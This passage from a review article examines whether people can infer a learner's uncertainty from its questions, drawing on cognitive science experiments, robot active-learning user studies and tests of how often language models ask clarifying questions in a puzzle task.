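Their second experiment produced the routes over coloured tiles that Milli and Dragan later reanalysed. People who were showing how to do the task made loops and detours through safe colours, and stayed on coloured tiles even when safe white ones were available. A standard algorithm that assumed everyone was just doing the task still learned the reward functions better from these people than from those who were just doing it.

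People signal that they are teaching by making movements that would otherwise be pointless, and an overseer may expect the same of a robot. When a robot shows extreme paths only to get a more reliable answer, the overseer could mistake the exaggeration for emphasis.

### Asking the same question twice

A question can change what someone believes even if it contains no new facts. Bonawitz and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when an adult repeats a question or asks a child to confirm an answer. In their example, a child guesses which of two cups hides a sticker. The adult can say the guess is correct, say it is incorrect, or ask a neutral question, such as "is that your final guess?"

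Let a be the probability that an adult who knows the answer confirms a right guess, and b the probability that they reject a wrong one. The model assumes that a knowledgeable adult almost never confirms a wrong guess or rejects a right one, so the neutral question makes up the rest. If the child thought both cups equally likely, then after a neutral question

odds that the guess was wrong = (1 − b) / (1 − a)

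If adults confirm right guesses as often as they reject wrong ones, the neutral question is equally likely after either, and the child learns nothing from it. But suppose they confirm 80 per cent of right guesses and reject only 40 per cent of wrong ones, because they don't like to discourage children. The neutral question then follows 20 per cent of right guesses and 60 per cent of wrong ones, so the odds are 3 to 1 that the guess was wrong, and the child should switch. An adult who doesn't know where the sticker is would ask the neutral question equally often after right and wrong guesses, so the child should learn nothing from it.

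Bonawitz and colleagues counted words in CHILDES, a large database of conversations with children, to see whether adults favour positive feedback. Positive words such as "right" and "yes" outnumbered their opposites by about 20 to 1, although the count doesn't measure how often the children deserved the praise. In three experiments, four- and five-year-olds changed their answers more often after a neutral question from a knowledgeable asker than from an ignorant one. Forgetfulness or confusion would not explain this difference, because either should affect both groups equally.

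A robot that is learning what a person wants resembles the ignorant asker. The dishes robot has a good reason to ask its height question twice, because people sometimes make mistakes. But a person who thinks the robot already knows the right answer may take the repetition as a hint that their first answer was wrong. If they then change their answer, the robot's probability for "low" falls from 88 per cent back to 50, and the robot has learned nothing from the two questions. Adults may be less prone to this, since earlier research that Bonawitz and colleagues cite found that four-year-olds changed their answers to repeated yes-or-no questions more than adults did.

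### What the asker wants to know

How people interpret a question also depends on what they think the asker's goal is. In a 1979 study by the psychologist Herbert Clark, researchers phoned liquor merchants and asked whether a bottle of Jim Beam cost more than $5. Merchants often gave the exact price if the caller had first mentioned wanting to buy some bourbon, but more often just said yes or no if the caller had first mentioned having $5 to spend.

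In *Why do you ask?*, Hawkins, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2015) built a Bayesian model of this behaviour. Their questioner picks the question whose likely answers would give the most information relevant to a private goal, minus a penalty for asking. The answerer then uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the question, as an overseer would infer the learner's belief.

For the whiskey call, the model assigned a probability of 0.18 to answering with the exact price after the remark about bourbon, and 0.11 after the remark about $5. A simpler answerer that addressed only the literal question treated the two calls alike.

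Hawkins and colleagues then tested people with a guessing game. A dalmatian, a poodle, a cat and a whale were behind four gates. The questioner wanted to find one of them but could ask only about the "dalmatian", "dog", "pet" or "animal", and the answerer could open only one gate in reply. Each of 125 people played both roles, and the researchers analysed data from 114 of them.

When asked about a dog, people usually revealed the poodle rather than the dalmatian, which the questioner could have asked for by name. Similarly, they usually revealed the cat when asked about a pet and the whale when asked about an animal. Predictions from the model that infers the questioner's goal correlated with people's answers at 0.95, compared with 0.8 for the model that takes the question literally.

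So adults can infer the reason for a question, at least when they know every question the asker could have chosen. The game tested only whether they could infer goals, because the questioner never knew where any of the animals were. An overseer may know neither the learner's goal nor what it is unsure about. Suppose the dishes robot is about to carry plates across a room without stacking them, and it asks only about what the job requires. It will ask about height whether or not it is unsure about stacking. An overseer who doesn't know about the job, and assumes the robot picks at random among its doubts, will put the probability that it is unsure about both height and stacking at 1/3. The correct probability is still 1/2, because the question provides no evidence about stacking.

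### Recognising a good question

An overseer who wants to infer a learner's beliefs from its questions needs some sense of which questions are worth asking from a given state of knowledge. Rothe, Lake and Gureckis (2018) studied this in *Do People Ask Good Questions?*, using a version of the game Battleship. Three ships, each two to four tiles long, are hidden on a grid of 36 tiles, in one of about 1.6 million possible arrangements. People saw a partly uncovered board and could ask anything in ordinary language, such as whether two ships were touching. The researchers calculated how much each question was expected to reveal.

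Rothe and colleagues found that people asked sensible and varied questions but rarely the best ones. When people judged questions that others had written, they strongly preferred the best. The researchers conclude that people find it hard to invent a very informative question, but not to recognise one.

This is encouraging for overseers, who only have to interpret the robot's questions. But the judges in this experiment knew what the asker was unsure of because they could see the board, whereas an overseer must infer what the robot is unsure of from its question. Being able to rank questions for one known state of knowledge would help, but the overseer would have to do this for every state of knowledge the robot might have and compare the results.

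The overseer would also have to value questions as the robot does. Rothe and colleagues point out that asking how many tiles the ships occupy would rule out many arrangements, so it scores well on information gain. But it scores badly on a second measure, the number of mistakes the answer would prevent when the player fills in the rest of the board. If the overseer judges questions by usefulness and the robot chooses them by information gain, the overseer will take a question about an unimportant detail as a sign of more serious doubt than the robot has.

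A good question may also affect what people think of the asker. Gibbs (2021), in *Knowing to Ask and Asking to Know*, showed 160 children aged four to seven a game in which two puppets tried to find out what a third had done. One puppet asked broad questions that could rule out several possibilities, and the other asked about one possibility at a time. Sixty per cent of the children said the puppet with the broad questions was the better questioner overall, more than would be expected by chance.

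The children did not clearly treat the puppet that asked efficient questions as more knowledgeable or capable. Only 54 per cent trusted it over the other puppet about how a new toy worked, 49 per cent thought it would be the better teacher, and 50 per cent would have gone to it for help with a broken toy. Gibbs argues that children do link good questions to knowledge and competence, because those who had more often preferred the efficient questions were more likely to pick that puppet as the teacher and the helper. But a child who just liked one puppet would also have picked it repeatedly. Adults might make the connection more readily, but it would be a mistake to make it with a robot, because a program can choose excellent questions while having very little information about what a person wants.

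### Telling what someone is trying to learn

People often seek information without using words, and researchers have tested directly whether observers can tell what they are trying to learn. Croom, Zhou and Firestone (2023), in *Seeing and understanding epistemic actions*, filmed 16 people shaking a closed box to find out what was in it. In one round they had to tell whether it held 5 coins or 15, and in the other whether it held a ball or a cube. A hundred observers then watched silent videos of both rounds, side by side, and judged which was which. They were right 76.2 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

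The contents might have given the answer away, since coins and a single large object move differently. In a later experiment, the box always held the same 20 small cubes, but the people shaking it didn't know this. Some were trying to judge the number of objects and others their shape. Observers still chose correctly 63.7 per cent of the time, and a new group did equally well with only two sentences of explanation. The researchers noticed that people often shook the box up and down to judge number and tilted it from side to side to judge shape.

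Observers could also identify the rounds when players answered wrongly. When the researchers made the task harder, only 4 of 18 players got both answers right, but observers identified the rounds correctly 65.9 per cent of the time and did better than chance even with players who got both wrong. In a final experiment, the researchers asked observers why people were shaking the boxes, without giving them options to choose from, and 75 per cent mentioned a search for information. *Learning looks different from doing* extends this work in four experiments and finds that observers can distinguish people who shook a box to learn something from people who shook it for a practical purpose, such as shuffling its contents.

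These results are close to what an overseer needs when a robot shows two paths. A person who sees the height vary may recognise a test of height, just as observers recognised a test of number. But when the contents were identical, observers choosing between only two possible aims were wrong more than a third of the time. Croom and colleagues also asked observers only what a player was trying to find out, not how uncertain the player was. A player who was nearly sure there were 20 objects might shake the box in much the same way as one who had no idea.

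### Telling how much someone knows

Aboody and Jara-Ettinger, in *From information-seeking actions (and their costs)*, showed forty adults an explorer deciding whether to fetch a map before searching an island for treasure. The adults then judged how much the explorer already knew about the treasure's location and how much the explorer expected the map to reveal.

An explorer who ignores the map may already know where the treasure is, or may think the map is useless or too far away. One who fetches it may also know the location, but check the map because doing so is easy. People's judgements correlated at 0.86 with the predictions of a model in which the explorer weighs the expected information against the effort of getting it.

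People who reason like this could take into account a robot's rule for when to stop asking questions. If each question carries a high penalty, a robot may stop while it still has large doubts, so its silence is weaker evidence of certainty than the silence of a robot that can ask freely. The overseer would need to know the penalty, just as the observers could see how much trouble the map would be.

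*People can infer the magnitude of other people's knowledge* reports two more experiments of this kind, in which the agent's actions never revealed exactly what the agent knew. People could still judge roughly how much the agent knew, and their judgements followed a model of the same type. If the agent were a robot, this would mean estimating how uncertain it was without knowing what it believed. An overseer could use that estimate to decide whether to expect more questions, but not to detect a robot that is confident and wrong.

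Aguirre, Brun and colleagues (2022), in *How do we interpret questions?*, found that people have particular trouble with this last case. In their videos, a speaker puts two unfamiliar objects into two boxes and leaves. While the speaker is away, a hand moves each object to another box. The speaker comes back and asks where "the dollow" is, without having said which object that is. The viewer can see into all the boxes, but some have backs that block the speaker's view. The researchers varied which boxes had backs and asked viewers which object was the dollow. Three groups of 64 English-speaking adults gave these answers and rated their certainty from 0 to 100:

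| What the speaker can see on returning | Most common choice | People who made it | Average certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object in its new box, and both original boxes empty | The object out of sight | 56 of 64 | 82 |
| Neither object, but one original box is empty | The object missing from that box | 53 of 64 | 61 |
| One object in its new box, and no sign that the other has moved | The object out of sight | 59 of 64 | 77 |

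In the second case, the speaker has lost track of both objects but can tell that only one is missing. Most adults worked this out, though less confidently, while children aged five to seven did not. In similar videos, 15 of 16 children solved the first case, but only 31 of 56 solved the second, which is no better than guessing.

In the third and most revealing case, the speaker has no reason to ask about either object, since he can see one and has no reason to doubt that the other is where he left it. Yet nearly everyone decided that he was asking about the object that had moved without his knowledge. Aguirre and colleagues repeated this case with 64 more people and let them answer that the dollow was neither object. Only three did, and 57 still chose the hidden object.

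People seem to assume that others ask about whatever they don't know, even if they couldn't be aware of the gap in their knowledge. This assumption is often reasonable. Aguirre and colleagues note that asking a question implies that the asker has noticed a gap, so viewers may have concluded that the speaker had somehow realised the object was missing.

The assumption is more dangerous when the learner asks nothing. The earlier robot that is confident and wrong about height is like the third speaker before he speaks. An overseer who expects robots to ask about whatever they don't know would take its silence as evidence that it had learned the right height. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment tested how people interpret a question, not silence.

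### From human askers to robots

The readers in most of these experiments could draw on their own experience of the sender's task. For example, someone who watches a stranger shake a box can imagine shaking it. Practice at teaching seemed to change how people read a teacher's points, which suggests that such experience matters. But few people have ever chosen a question by its expected information gain over thousands of possible reward functions. They may interpret a robot's questions as they would a person's, without feeling that they are guessing.

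The experiments also gave participants a short list of possibilities, such as two aims, two objects or four questions, whereas a robot's belief covers many features at once and changes with every answer. None of the experiments had people follow a series of questions and estimate the asker's belief after each one, so they can't show how quickly an overseer's errors would shrink or build up.

The experiment with the lines suggests a way to find out why an overseer misreads a robot. Researchers could show people either informative or revealing questions, and independently vary whether they say the robot chose its questions to learn or to inform. If people read informative questions well once they knew the robot's purpose, a sentence of explanation would solve much of the problem. If they still read them badly, either the questions contain too little evidence or people can't extract it, and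 the robot would have to ask different questions or state its doubts outright.

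## User studies: people teaching robots that ask questions

In small studies by roboticists, unlike in the laboratory experiments, people teach a robot that asks a series of questions, and then report what they think the robot has learned.

### Questions asked with gestures

To test their proposal that questions make a learner transparent, Chao and colleagues had people teach Simon, a humanoid robot with arms, a head and ears that light up. Simon learned concepts from pairs of paper cutouts that a person laid out on a table. There were 24 cutouts, each with its own combination of colour, shape and size, which gave 552 possible pairs. To teach "house", for example, a person laid out several pairs and told Simon which were houses. They could also test Simon by asking whether a pair was a house.

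Simon kept a list of the rules that best fit the examples so far. To choose a pair to ask about, it looked for one that split these rules as evenly as possible, so that either answer would remove about half of them. If the rules are equally likely and the teacher makes no mistakes, this method picks the question with the largest expected information gain.

Simon could not yet speak, so it asked by pointing at the piece the teacher should replace, looking towards a group of cutouts and lighting its ears in the colour of the new piece. Seven of the nine people in the pilot saw these gestures, and nobody had told them what to expect. Five of the seven understood from the gestures that Simon needed more examples, but not that they were questions about particular pairs. One interpretation was that Simon's ears turned red when it was angry.

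| What the teacher saw | People | Average accuracy of the concepts Simon learned | Average time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gestures, which they understood | 2 | 94% | 20 minutes |
| No gestures | 2 | 80% | 25 minutes |
| Gestures, which they misunderstood | 5 | 71% | 32 minutes |

People who misunderstood the gestures gave Simon examples that taught it nothing about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for people who saw no gestures. Chao and colleagues suspect that the first group stopped keeping track of their examples because Simon seemed to be doing it for them. Averages over two people are very weak evidence, but they suggest how a question that an overseer can't interpret might do more harm than not asking one.

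The researchers also asked everyone how well Simon had learned each concept. For eight of the nine people, the estimates did not correlate with what Simon had learned. Some people described a concept as half learned when Simon had learned it perfectly. The exception was a man who answered every question and believed, correctly, that Simon had learned all four concepts. But he too had given up keeping track of what Simon knew, so he became sceptical when the questions stopped and ran many tests to make sure.

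### A robot that speaks, in four modes

Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, gave Simon a voice, so that it could ask a teacher to replace the bottom piece with a large pink circle, for example. Each of 24 people taught it four concepts, one in each of these modes:

- **Silent:** Simon never asked anything.
- **Constant:** Simon asked for a new pair after every example the teacher labelled.
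- **Selective:** Simon asked only after an example that taught it nothing, or once more than 80 per cent of the possible pairs would teach it nothing.
- **On request:** Simon asked only when the teacher invited a question.

After each session, people estimated what percentage of future pairs Simon would identify correctly. They overestimated its actual accuracy when it was silent and underestimated it when it asked questions, but their estimates were closer when it asked.

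Both errors affected when people stopped teaching. Only 6 of the 24 participants taught the silent robot exactly the right rule, so most stopped too soon. When Simon asked questions, it needed fewer examples to find the rule, but people kept teaching afterward, and the sessions were not significantly shorter.

The underestimates may have arisen because a question shows that some doubt remains but not how much. If Simon has 64 equally likely rules left and can always find a pair that splits them evenly, it needs six more answers to find the right one, compared with one more answer if it has two rules left. In either case, the answer to its next question gives one bit of information, and the question may look much the same to the teacher.

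Everyone taught the silent robot first, so some of the later improvement could have come from practice. Each mode also had its own concept, and people disagreed about which concepts were harder.

### Questions whose answers the robot already knew

Some of Simon's questions gave teachers a false impression because Simon could ask for only one new piece at a time. When it wanted to replace both pieces on the table, it asked for the new ones one after the other, and the pair formed after the first swap could be one it already understood.

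Suppose Simon has learned that a house needs a pink triangle on top and a square below, but is unsure whether the square has to be green. The table holds an orange circle on a yellow triangle. The most useful pair to ask about would be a pink triangle on an orange square, so Simon first asks the teacher to put a pink triangle on top. This creates a pink triangle on a yellow triangle, which Simon already knows is not a house. A teacher who assumed Simon was asking about this pair would think it was still unsure whether the bottom piece had to be a square.

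Several people found these requests odd and tested Simon on the pair in between, and it answered correctly. One of them said he could no longer be sure that Simon was asking for the right examples. Others said the selective robot's questions were confusing because they seemed random. That robot was especially likely to make such requests because it often waited until few informative pairs were left, and those pairs rarely shared a piece with the one on the table.

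Cakmak and colleagues also measured how often people answered a question on their next turn. People answered a larger share of the constant robot's questions than of the selective robot's, although the researchers had expected them to cooperate more with a robot that asked less often. Most of the selective robot's questions that people declined were uninformative. The researchers conclude that people could tell when a question was uninformative, either by keeping track of what Simon knew or by testing it.

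Before answering a learner's question, an overseer can test their reading of it by asking the learner to predict the answer. A robot that shows two paths could say which one it expects the person to choose and how sure it is. If the robot is nearly certain, its question is poor evidence of doubt.

### Reading the paths of a robot arm

The questions in these studies were about whether a pair belonged to a concept. Habibian and colleagues instead studied questions that asked people to compare two paths. They started with revealing questions because they reasoned that people who couldn't interpret those would be unlikely to interpret more ambiguous ones.

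In an online survey, 50 people watched videos of a robot arm learning the three preferences used in the simulations, which were about height, a ball and a bowl. Each person saw six sets of three questions. The robot was unsure only about height in half of the sets, and about both height and the ball in the other half. After each set, people rated how well the robot understood each preference, from 1 (completely unsure) to 5 (fully understood).

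A second survey of 50 people tested whether it is clearer to reveal one preference at a time. The robot was always unsure about height and the ball. It either revealed its state of knowledge about every preference in each question or dealt with a single preference per question. The average ratings in the two surveys were:

| Survey | What the robot was unsure about | Height | Ball | Bowl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
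| First | Height | 2.71 | 4.67 | 4.15 |
| First | Height and ball | 2.22 | 2.17 | 3.57 |
| Second, all preferences in each question | Height and ball | 2.48 | 2.18 | 3.38 |
| Second, one preference per question | Height and ball | 2.22 | 2.34 | 3.66 |

In every row, people on average gave lower ratings to the preferences the robot was unsure about. They were better at ranking the preferences by the robot's confidence than at judging how confident it was in each. When the robot was unsure only about height, people rated height lowest, but the rating of 2.71 was close to the middle of the scale, so they weren't convinced that the robot was unsure of it.

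The bowl ratings suggest that when a robot is unsure about one preference, people can think it is unsure about others too. The robot was confident about the bowl throughout, but the average rating fell from 4.15 to 3.57 when the robot had a second doubt. Habibian and colleagues did not test this difference. The drop may have come from the questions themselves, because the robot picked them from a list of randomly generated pairs, and in one example a path ended slightly to the side of the bowl.

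The second survey found no significant difference between the two ways of revealing preferences (p = 0.66), and the researchers conclude that people read both equally well. However, the test compared ratings averaged over all three preferences, which were almost identical at 2.68 and 2.74. Clearer questions should lower the ratings for height and the ball and raise the rating for the bowl, so these changes would partly cancel out in the average. A better measure is the gap between the bowl's rating and the average of the other two, which was 1.05 when each question covered everything and 1.38 when it covered one preference. That difference could be due to chance, but the survey does not rule out an advantage for simpler questions.

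Neither survey included informative questions, so neither could compare the two kinds.

### Teaching the arm in person

In the first of two in-person studies, 10 people taught a real robot arm to stack dishes, mark targets and sort objects onto shelves. They did each task with a robot that asked informative questions and with one that used the combined rule, which also rewards questions for being revealing. After eight questions, they rated several statements from 1 to 7, with higher numbers for a more favourable view of the robot:

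| What people rated | Informative | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| The questions were easy to answer | 4.12 | 5.40 |
| The questions revealed what the robot had learned | 3.12 | 5.22 |
| The robot focused on specific parts of the task | 3.72 | 4.97 |
| The final behaviour matched what the person wanted | 5.47 | 5.92 |

The first three differences were statistically significant and the last was not, so people who taught the combined robot felt better informed without noticing any loss in what it learned. They also found its questions easier, which had not been clear from the simulations.

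These ratings measure whether people felt informed. The researchers did not ask participants what they thought the robot knew, so nobody could check whether they were right to feel informed. The statistical tests also overstate the certainty of the results because they treat several ratings from the same person as independent. The tests have 78 degrees of freedom for error, but only 10 people took part.

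The second study, with 10 new people, addressed both of the overseer's problems. To see whether people could tell what a robot had failed to learn, Habibian and colleagues changed the sorting task so that the robot could learn which shelf to use and how far back to place a cup, but never which cup to pick up. After the robot had asked 12 questions, people rated how well it had learned each of the three, from 1 to 7.

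People who taught the informative robot gave middling ratings to everything. They rated its knowledge of the shelf at 4.50 and of the distance at 4.15, although it had learned both. The combined robot's ratings were 6.05 and 6.60. The researchers report that people also recognised that the combined robot had not learned which cup to pick up. The size of that effect is unclear because the appendix gives the same figures for the cup as for a separate rating of the robot's interpretability, apparently by mistake.

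The researchers tested whether people could tell when a robot was ready. Participants taught it to stack dishes and could deploy it after any question, up to 12. By the researchers' measure, the robot was typically ready after two to four questions. Nobody chose to deploy the informative robot, so everyone answered all 12 of its questions. People deployed the combined robot after about six.

Six is a good result, since a few extra questions are a reasonable precaution. But people may have reached that number through simpler reasoning than the model describes. The combined robot's paths come to match its learned behaviour, so a person who sees two acceptable ways to stack the dishes can decide that the robot is ready without inferring anything about its uncertainty. People can't judge the informative robot this way because its paths are more extreme.

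The study didn't test whether people can also tell from a robot's questions when it is confident and wrong. When the combined robot failed to learn about the cups, it was still uncertain about them and could show this in its questions.

### Naming what the teaching left out

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, by Merker and colleagues, the robot looks for features the person has neglected, which vary widely between their demonstrations. It names these features when it asks for new demonstrations. What counts as wide variation depends on the feature, so the researchers simulate demonstrators who attend to some features and ignore others, and record how much each feature varies in each case.

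The robot then compares the real demonstrations with these records. Suppose the distance to a laptop varies widely over ten demonstrations, and this much variation is six times as likely from someone who ignored the laptop as from someone who paid attention to it. The odds that the person ignored the laptop are then six times what they were. The robot does this calculation for every combination of features and picks the most probable one. It first uses a language model to classify which features are relevant to the task, so that it doesn't ask about things that don't matter, such as the distance to an apple.

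Merker and colleagues tested the method with 12 people, who moved a real robot arm by hand to show it how to carry a mug. Everyone knew the four aims, which were to keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and avoid electronics and people. The researchers asked them to focus their demonstrations on whatever the robot did not understand.

Each person taught the robot in three ways. In one, the robot asked for demonstrations without giving any guidance. In another, it first carried the mug the way it had learned so far. In the third, it named the feature it was unsure about. The researchers chose which feature the robot neglected and made sure it always named that feature.

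Which feature people emphasised is the closest thing in this study to a test of an overseer's inference. After hearing the feature named, nearly everyone said they had emphasised it. After watching the robot carry the mug, people often emphasised the wrong feature. Watching the robot once shows people what it would do, but they have to guess which parts of the motion it is sure about.

The effect on the robot's learning was small and depended on how it used the demonstrations. On a scale where 1 is the full range from the worst available behaviour to the best, the robot improved by 0.021 when it had named the feature. It got worse by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 when people had watched it first. But when the robot named the feature, it also gave the new demonstrations extra weight as evidence about that feature. Without this weighting, it got worse by 0.017 even when it had named the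 feature. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant.

The explanation therefore helped largely by guiding how the robot interpreted the person. After asking someone to attend to the laptop, the robot could assume that they had. With the explanation, people did not find the work significantly less demanding. Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot first, and two preferred no guidance.

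### Asking about the neglected features

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker et al.) replaces the extra demonstrations with comparisons between two paths. The robot discards its belief about the neglected features before it starts, so choosing questions by information gain leads it to ask about them. The robot also assumes that irrelevant features matter very little.

This can partly solve the problem of a robot that is confident and wrong. The earlier robot never asked about height because it was wrongly 99 per cent sure that the person wanted the dishes carried high. If it noticed that height had varied widely in the person's demonstrations, it would discard that belief and return to even odds. A height question would then be worth 0.47 bits instead of 0.02, and the overseer would see the robot ask it.

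However, if the person had carried the dishes high in every demonstration, perhaps because a box was in the way, height would have varied very little. The robot would treat this consistency as a sign of good teaching and keep its mistaken belief.

In simulation, the method's largest advantage over standard information-gain questions was 30.8 per cent, more than twice the average gain after five questions. The method reached this advantage after four questions in a task where a robot carried a utensil near a stove and a person, and the demonstrations had neglected both how close the utensil came to the person and whether it pointed at them. Part of the benefit came from ignoring irrelevant features, but a robot that did only this learned less well than one that also discarded its beliefs about the neglected features.

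The researchers also planned movements for a real robot arm carrying a knife in a kitchen with a cat on the counter. When the initial demonstrations had neglected the distance to the cat, the arm still carried the knife much closer to the cat after 10 questions with the standard method than with the new one.

A study with 12 people tested the new questions and the spoken doubts separately. Each person taught a simulated robot to carry a mug in four conditions. The robot asked either standard or better-aimed questions. It also either gave no explanation or named the neglected feature and asked people to focus on it. In every condition, people answered 10 questions about each of two tasks. The initial demonstrations had neglected the laptop in one task and the person in the other.

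Both changes significantly improved what the robot learned. Each helped by a similar amount on its own, and the robot did best with both. The changes had different effects on the people:

| What people rated | Effect of better-aimed questions | Effect of naming the feature |
|---|---|---|
| How easy it was to choose between the paths | Not significant (p = 0.166) | Easier (p = 0.002) |
| Whether they understood what each question was for | Not significant (p = 0.382) | Clearer (p = 0.026) |
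| Whether the questions covered what mattered | Not significant (p = 0.323) | Not significant (p = 0.113) |
| How demanding the work was | Not significant (p = 0.985) | Less demanding (p = 0.002) |

The second row, which matters most to an overseer, shows that people did not report understanding the better-aimed questions any more easily. Those questions should have been easier to read because they concentrated on the robot's real doubts. The study was too small to rule out a modest improvement, but it suggests that aiming a question at a doubt is not enough to make the doubt clear to people.

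The people also answered differently from the simulated users, who considered only the feature the robot named and in the long run taught the robot less well as a result. Real people taught the robot better with the explanation than without it, at least over 10 questions. They may have kept weighing the other features despite the instruction. One person said they liked to balance the features themselves, and another was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the rest.

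### Stating the doubt or leaving it to be inferred

If an overseer only needs to know which feature a robot is unsure about, the evidence favours telling them directly. People who watched the robot carry the mug often picked the wrong feature, and people who saw better-aimed comparisons did not feel they understood the comparisons better. Telling people in a sentence helped in both studies.

The strongest evidence on the other side is the first survey by Habibian and colleagues, where people identified the robot's doubts from three questions without any words. But those questions were chosen only to reveal its doubts, and in simulation the robot learned no faster from such questions than from random ones. A robot that states its doubts in words can still choose its paths for information gain.

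Nobody has directly compared revealing questions with informative questions that come with a spoken doubt. Merker and colleagues measured how well the robot learned and how people felt about its questions, but not what people thought it had learned. A direct comparison would show each kind of question to a different group, then ask both groups what the robot had and had not learned.

Such a comparison should also include statements that are sometimes wrong. In both studies by Merker and colleagues, the researchers supplied the true neglected feature, so people could safely believe what they heard. In practice, the statement would depend on the robot's own diagnosis. An overseer could partly check it against the paths. If a robot says it is unsure about the laptop but its two paths pass the laptop at the same distance, either the statement or the choice of paths is wrong.

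A robot's statement about its uncertainty can be true and still leave out much of what an overseer needs. "I am uncertain about the distance to the laptop" could come from a robot that has learned almost nothing about how close to go or from one that has nearly settled on a distance. The statement also leaves out what the robot currently plans to do. People who preferred to watch the robot first valued seeing that plan. One said that seeing the path the robot rated best made its flaws easier to find and correct.

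An overseer can therefore use a robot's words to identify a doubt, and watch it perform the learned behaviour to judge whether its best guess is acceptable. A robot could easily provide both kinds of evidence, but neither study tested them together.

### When teachers expect too much or too little

Across the studies, people tended to trust a robot too much when it was silent and too little when it kept asking questions. Cakmak and colleagues found both errors in the same group. The 10 people who never deployed the informative robot undertrusted it even more, since it had been ready for most of the session.

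Overrating a robot is a more serious error for an overseer than underrating it, because the overseer may put it to work before it is ready. When a robot asks questions, the risk at least shifts towards underrating it. But if people read every question as a sign of serious doubt, they cannot use the questions to judge when teaching is complete.

People probably overrate robots for reasons other than silence, too. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots and compared when each robot learned with when it appeared to learn. In some of the studies, the robot learned nothing during the session, but its gaze and scripted responses made it seem to adapt. People changed the timing of their demonstrations and exaggerated their movements to suit the robot.

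Dallas and colleagues selected the 20 studies from a single reference list and classified them by their own scale, so the review can't establish how common this is. The review does offer a possible explanation for why people overrated the silent robot. Simon acknowledged each labelled example with a word such as "okay" or "thank you", even if the example had taught it nothing. When it asked no questions, people could judge it only by these replies and its answers to tests.

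The studies also differ in how well they can support conclusions about an overseer's understanding, because only some of them compared people's impressions with the truth:

| Study | People | What they reported | Did the researchers check it against what the robot knew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chao and colleagues | 9 | How well Simon had learned each concept | Yes |
| Cakmak and colleagues | 24 | How accurate Simon would be | Yes |
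| Habibian and colleagues, surveys | 50 in each | Which preferences the robot understood | Yes |
| Habibian and colleagues, first in-person study | 10 | Whether the questions seemed revealing | No |
| Habibian and colleagues, second in-person study | 10 | What the robot had learned and when to deploy it | Yes |
| Merker and colleagues, demonstrations | 12 | Which feature they had emphasised | Indirectly |
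| Merker and colleagues, comparisons | 12 | Whether they understood the questions | No |

Groups of 10 or 12 people are large enough to reveal a large difference, such as the one between deploying a robot after six questions and never deploying it, but not to show that a mistake is rare. If none of 10 people makes a mistake, the true rate could still be about one in four.

The tasks were also simple, since people had to keep track of only two to four preferences, which the researchers had usually listed for them. If each preference is either settled or in doubt, a robot learning three preferences can be in 8 states, and one learning ten can be in 1,024. Habibian and colleagues expect that questions revealing everything at once may stop working as the number of preferences grows. People would then have to work out which of many differences between two paths matter. A robot that revealed one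 preference at a time would need many more questions.

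## Tests of language models: whether clarifying questions track uncertainty

The robots in these studies store their beliefs as probabilities and choose questions by a rule that their designers wrote. A language model does not have to do either. It generates its reply token by token, and its training and prompt determine whether that reply is a question or an attempt at the task. It may have no explicit belief for an overseer to recover, and nobody can look up its rule for choosing questions.

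An overseer can still use Bayes' rule, but researchers now have to measure the choice rule. To do that, they need a measure of the model's uncertainty that doesn't depend on its questions. They can then count how often the model asks when its uncertainty is high and when it is low.

Language models have an advantage over a robot that shows two paths because they ask in words. A question such as "Do you mean the clockwise spiral or the counter-clockwise one?" shows the overseer what the model is unsure about. It is harder for the overseer to know what to conclude when the model asks nothing.

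### Measuring doubt and asking separately

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) took both measurements in a puzzle task. A person sees a target pattern of four blocks and tells an AI model which pieces to place. The model can't see the target, only 24 pieces, many of them similar. If the person asks for the pink spiral and there are two, the model should find out which one they mean.

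The researchers took recorded games between people and an AI model and replayed the instructions, one at a time, to three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Each model received the pieces as images in one version and as written descriptions in another. In a separate request, the researchers gave the model the same information and asked it to assign a probability to each of the 24 pieces. The model did not use these stated probabilities to choose its action.

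GPT-4.1's stated probabilities contained some information about whether its placements were right. The average probability it stated for the pieces it placed was 55 per cent, and it placed 53 per cent of them correctly. But when a right placement and a wrong one were paired at random, the right one had the higher stated probability only 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

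Whether the models responded to a difficulty depended on its source. The researchers made the instructions less specific in steps, from one that gave the piece's number, colour and pattern to just "Place the next piece." With each step, the models' stated uncertainty rose by 0.45 to 0.74 bits. They also placed pieces less often, with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 doing so on 21 to 25 per cent fewer of all turns at each step.

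The researchers then kept the instruction the same and changed the other pieces, from ones that looked nothing like the target to ones that closely resembled it. Accuracy fell by 12 to 25 percentage points per step, about as much as it had with vaguer instructions. Yet stated uncertainty rose by only 0.08 to 0.28 bits, and the models almost never became more likely to hold back. A model would often choose one look-alike almost as confidently as it had chosen the right piece, instead of dividing its confidence among them. Like the robot that is confident and wrong about height, the model then has no doubt that would lead it to ask a question.

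### What silence means for different models

Given the original instructions, the models rarely asked for clarification. When they did, they nearly always named the piece causing the confusion. They made general remarks about being unsure on less than 1 per cent of turns.

| Model | How it saw the pieces | Turns on which it asked for clarification | Placements that were wrong | Average stated uncertainty when it placed a piece |
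|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Images | 3.5% | 47% | 2.3 bits |
| GPT-4.1 | Text | 1.6% | 34% | 2.1 bits |
| GPT-5 | Images | 16.7% | 42% | 0.7 bits |
| GPT-5 | Text | 23.8% | 28% | 0.8 bits |
| GPT-5.5 | Images | 6.2% | 33% | 1.0 bits |
| GPT-5.5 | Text | 8.8% | 30% | 1.1 bits |

With images, an overseer who assumed that a model had understood whenever it asked no question would have been wrong about a third to a half of the time. The overseer also could not have ranked the models by how often they asked, because GPT-5.5 asked much less than GPT-5 with images but made fewer mistakes when it went ahead without asking.

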